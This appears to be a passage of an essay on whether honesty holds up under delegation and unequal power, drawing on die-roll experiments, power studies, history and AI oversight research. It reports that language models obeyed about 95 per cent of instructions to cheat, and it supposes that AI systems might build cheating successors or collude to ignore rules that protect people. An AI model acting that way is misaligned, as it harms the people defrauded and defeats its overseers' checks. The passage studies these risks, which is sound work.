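*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people were less honest when a computer program reported for them. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned a cent for each spot reported. There was no penalty for lying, so fear of punishment can't explain the results. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95 per cent were honest. The share fell to about 75 per cent when people had to tell the program which number to report for each roll, about 50 per cent when they chose example data to train it, and about 15 per cent when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

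The dial let people ask for profit without specifying the lie that would produce it. The last figure somewhat exaggerates the change, though, because the researchers counted every setting short of complete accuracy as dishonest. Participants could earn at most 60 cents in total, so the study shows little about serious wrongdoing. Still, many people seem to have a narrow rule, like those in the table, that stops them from telling a lie but not from arranging for one. An AI system that learned its rules from human examples might learn the same narrow rule.

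When people delegate to another person, that person's conscience is also a safeguard. Köbis and colleagues asked people and language models to carry out written instructions from other participants. People obeyed only about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, all since superseded, obeyed about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in a task about evading tax. A specific prohibition at the end of the instructions reduced cheating most, while general reminders about fairness often made little difference to the newer models.

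In another experiment, participants saw what agents had reported in the past before choosing one, and they preferred dishonest agents. An AI system that builds its own successor would have even more choice, because it could make an agent willing to cheat instead of having to find one.

### People who cannot refuse, punish or leave

Most people learn their rules among others who can refuse an unfair offer, retaliate or end a friendship. Experiments can remove these protections. In a *dictator game*, the recipient must accept whatever the other player gives. Christoph Engel's 2011 review found that dictators gave away about 28 per cent of the money on average. In ultimatum games, where recipients can refuse, average offers are about 40 per cent. The difference was larger among the students in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment. In the versions without delegation, 35 per cent chose the fair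 division when nobody could punish them, compared with 63 per cent when someone could.

In 2015 Samuel Bendahan and colleagues tested whether more power makes people behave worse. They put some participants in charge of a group's money and varied how many followers and how many choices each leader had. Leaders could take extra money for themselves by leaving the group as a whole with less, and those with more followers or more choices did this more often. In a second experiment, people who had scored high on honesty took less at first, but over time power affected them too. This is fairly direct evidence against the stability claim for ordinary human honesty, though the sums were small and there seems to be no large independent replication.

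Other famous findings about power are less reliable. In a 2010 study by Joris Lammers, Diederik Stapel and Adam Galinsky, people who recalled a time they had power condemned cheating more strongly but cheated more themselves. Stapel later admitted inventing data for many of his papers, so this result needs independent confirmation. In 2013 Andy Yap and colleagues reported that people cheated more after adopting expansive, powerful-looking postures. Later tests of such postures found that people felt a little more powerful but generally did not behave differently.

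The Stanford prison experiment of 1971, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, is also weak evidence. Thibault Le Texier showed in 2019 that the organisers had coached the guards on how to behave. When Alex Haslam and Stephen Reicher ran a prison study with the BBC in 2001, many guards were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them. Power affects people differently, and much depends on what they think their role requires.

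History includes much larger differences in power. King Leopold II of Belgium had to work with a parliament and a constitution at home, but from 1885 to 1908 he ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession. His agents took hostages, killed people and cut off hands to force villagers to collect rubber. The population may have fallen by millions, although the records are poor. The same king treated people far worse where they had less power to resist him, but racism and distance also mattered, so unequal power can't be the whole explanation.

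Animals have even less power to resist. People kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, mostly chickens, and keep many of them in conditions they would consider cruel for a dog. In an experiment Brock Bastian and colleagues published in 2012, participants who expected to eat meat soon attributed fewer mental abilities to the animals it came from than participants who expected to eat fruit. This looks like a form of disengagement Bandura describes, in which people lower their opinion of those they harm.

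However, people sometimes care about and protect those who can do little for them. The British campaign against the slave trade succeeded despite a large economic cost, although revolts by enslaved people helped. Animals can't reward or punish anyone, yet Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle, horses and sheep in 1822. In 2018 about 63 per cent of California's voters approved a measure that required more space for hens, calves and breeding pigs.

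These reforms still depended on equality among people. Abolitionists and animal campaigners had to persuade their fellow citizens and then use the law against those who disagreed. Leopold lost the Congo because foreign campaigners and the Belgian parliament could put pressure on him. If one agent had held all the power, the victims would have depended entirely on whether that agent cared about them.

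### How much institutions do

Someone who hires a builder or a lawyer rarely has to rely on that person's character alone. Voudouris and colleagues, in a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, say that norms and institutions make delegating to people "tolerably safe". AI systems lack these restraints, and they are hard to supervise because they work quickly and fail in unfamiliar ways. The paper is mainly about how to improve human supervision, and it lists five obstacles: biased judgement, disagreement about values, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and work that supervisors lack the expertise to check.

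If people stay honest largely because of institutions, their good behaviour is weaker evidence that constraints can hold without them. Bandura likewise thinks that societies need safeguards against cruelty in addition to personal standards, because people who are otherwise considerate can contribute to great harm when each plays only a small part in it.

Byrnes puts more weight on people's own wish to follow and enforce norms. Someone who installs a burglar alarm has to trust the alarm company, and if she checks its reputation, she has to trust whoever reports it. Votes, taxes and weapons raise the same problem, because any official who guards against cheating could also cheat. He also points out that giving a deeply corrupt society a good constitution doesn't quickly make its government honest. Institutions and personal constraints therefore seem to depend on each other, and a society of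 AI systems that had no wish to follow or enforce norms couldn't simply borrow human institutions.

*Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) gives a more hopeful account of building institutions for AI. It treats alignment as a continuing problem of government, which people should manage with boundaries, rules and feedback, and presents any such arrangement as imperfect but correctable. That approach would suit AI systems that remain among overseers and peers who can catch their mistakes. Having many peers isn't enough, though, because a thousand copies of one system might share the same fault, and different systems could agree to ignore rules that protect people. Byrnes thinks superintelligent systems might find ways to enforce agreements with one another, perhaps by jointly building a successor and then shutting down. Such an agreement would protect humans only if the systems had reason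 to include them.

Developers can also avoid relying on one system for everything. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves within a mathematical model that a person should be willing to delegate every decision to an agent only if its values are almost perfectly aligned with theirs. Delegating a particular kind of task can make sense with only moderate alignment if the agent's better knowledge or wider abilities bring enough benefit. A charity might reasonably let the fundraising system draft appeals for a person to check, but not let it send them unchecked, change its own code or design its replacement.
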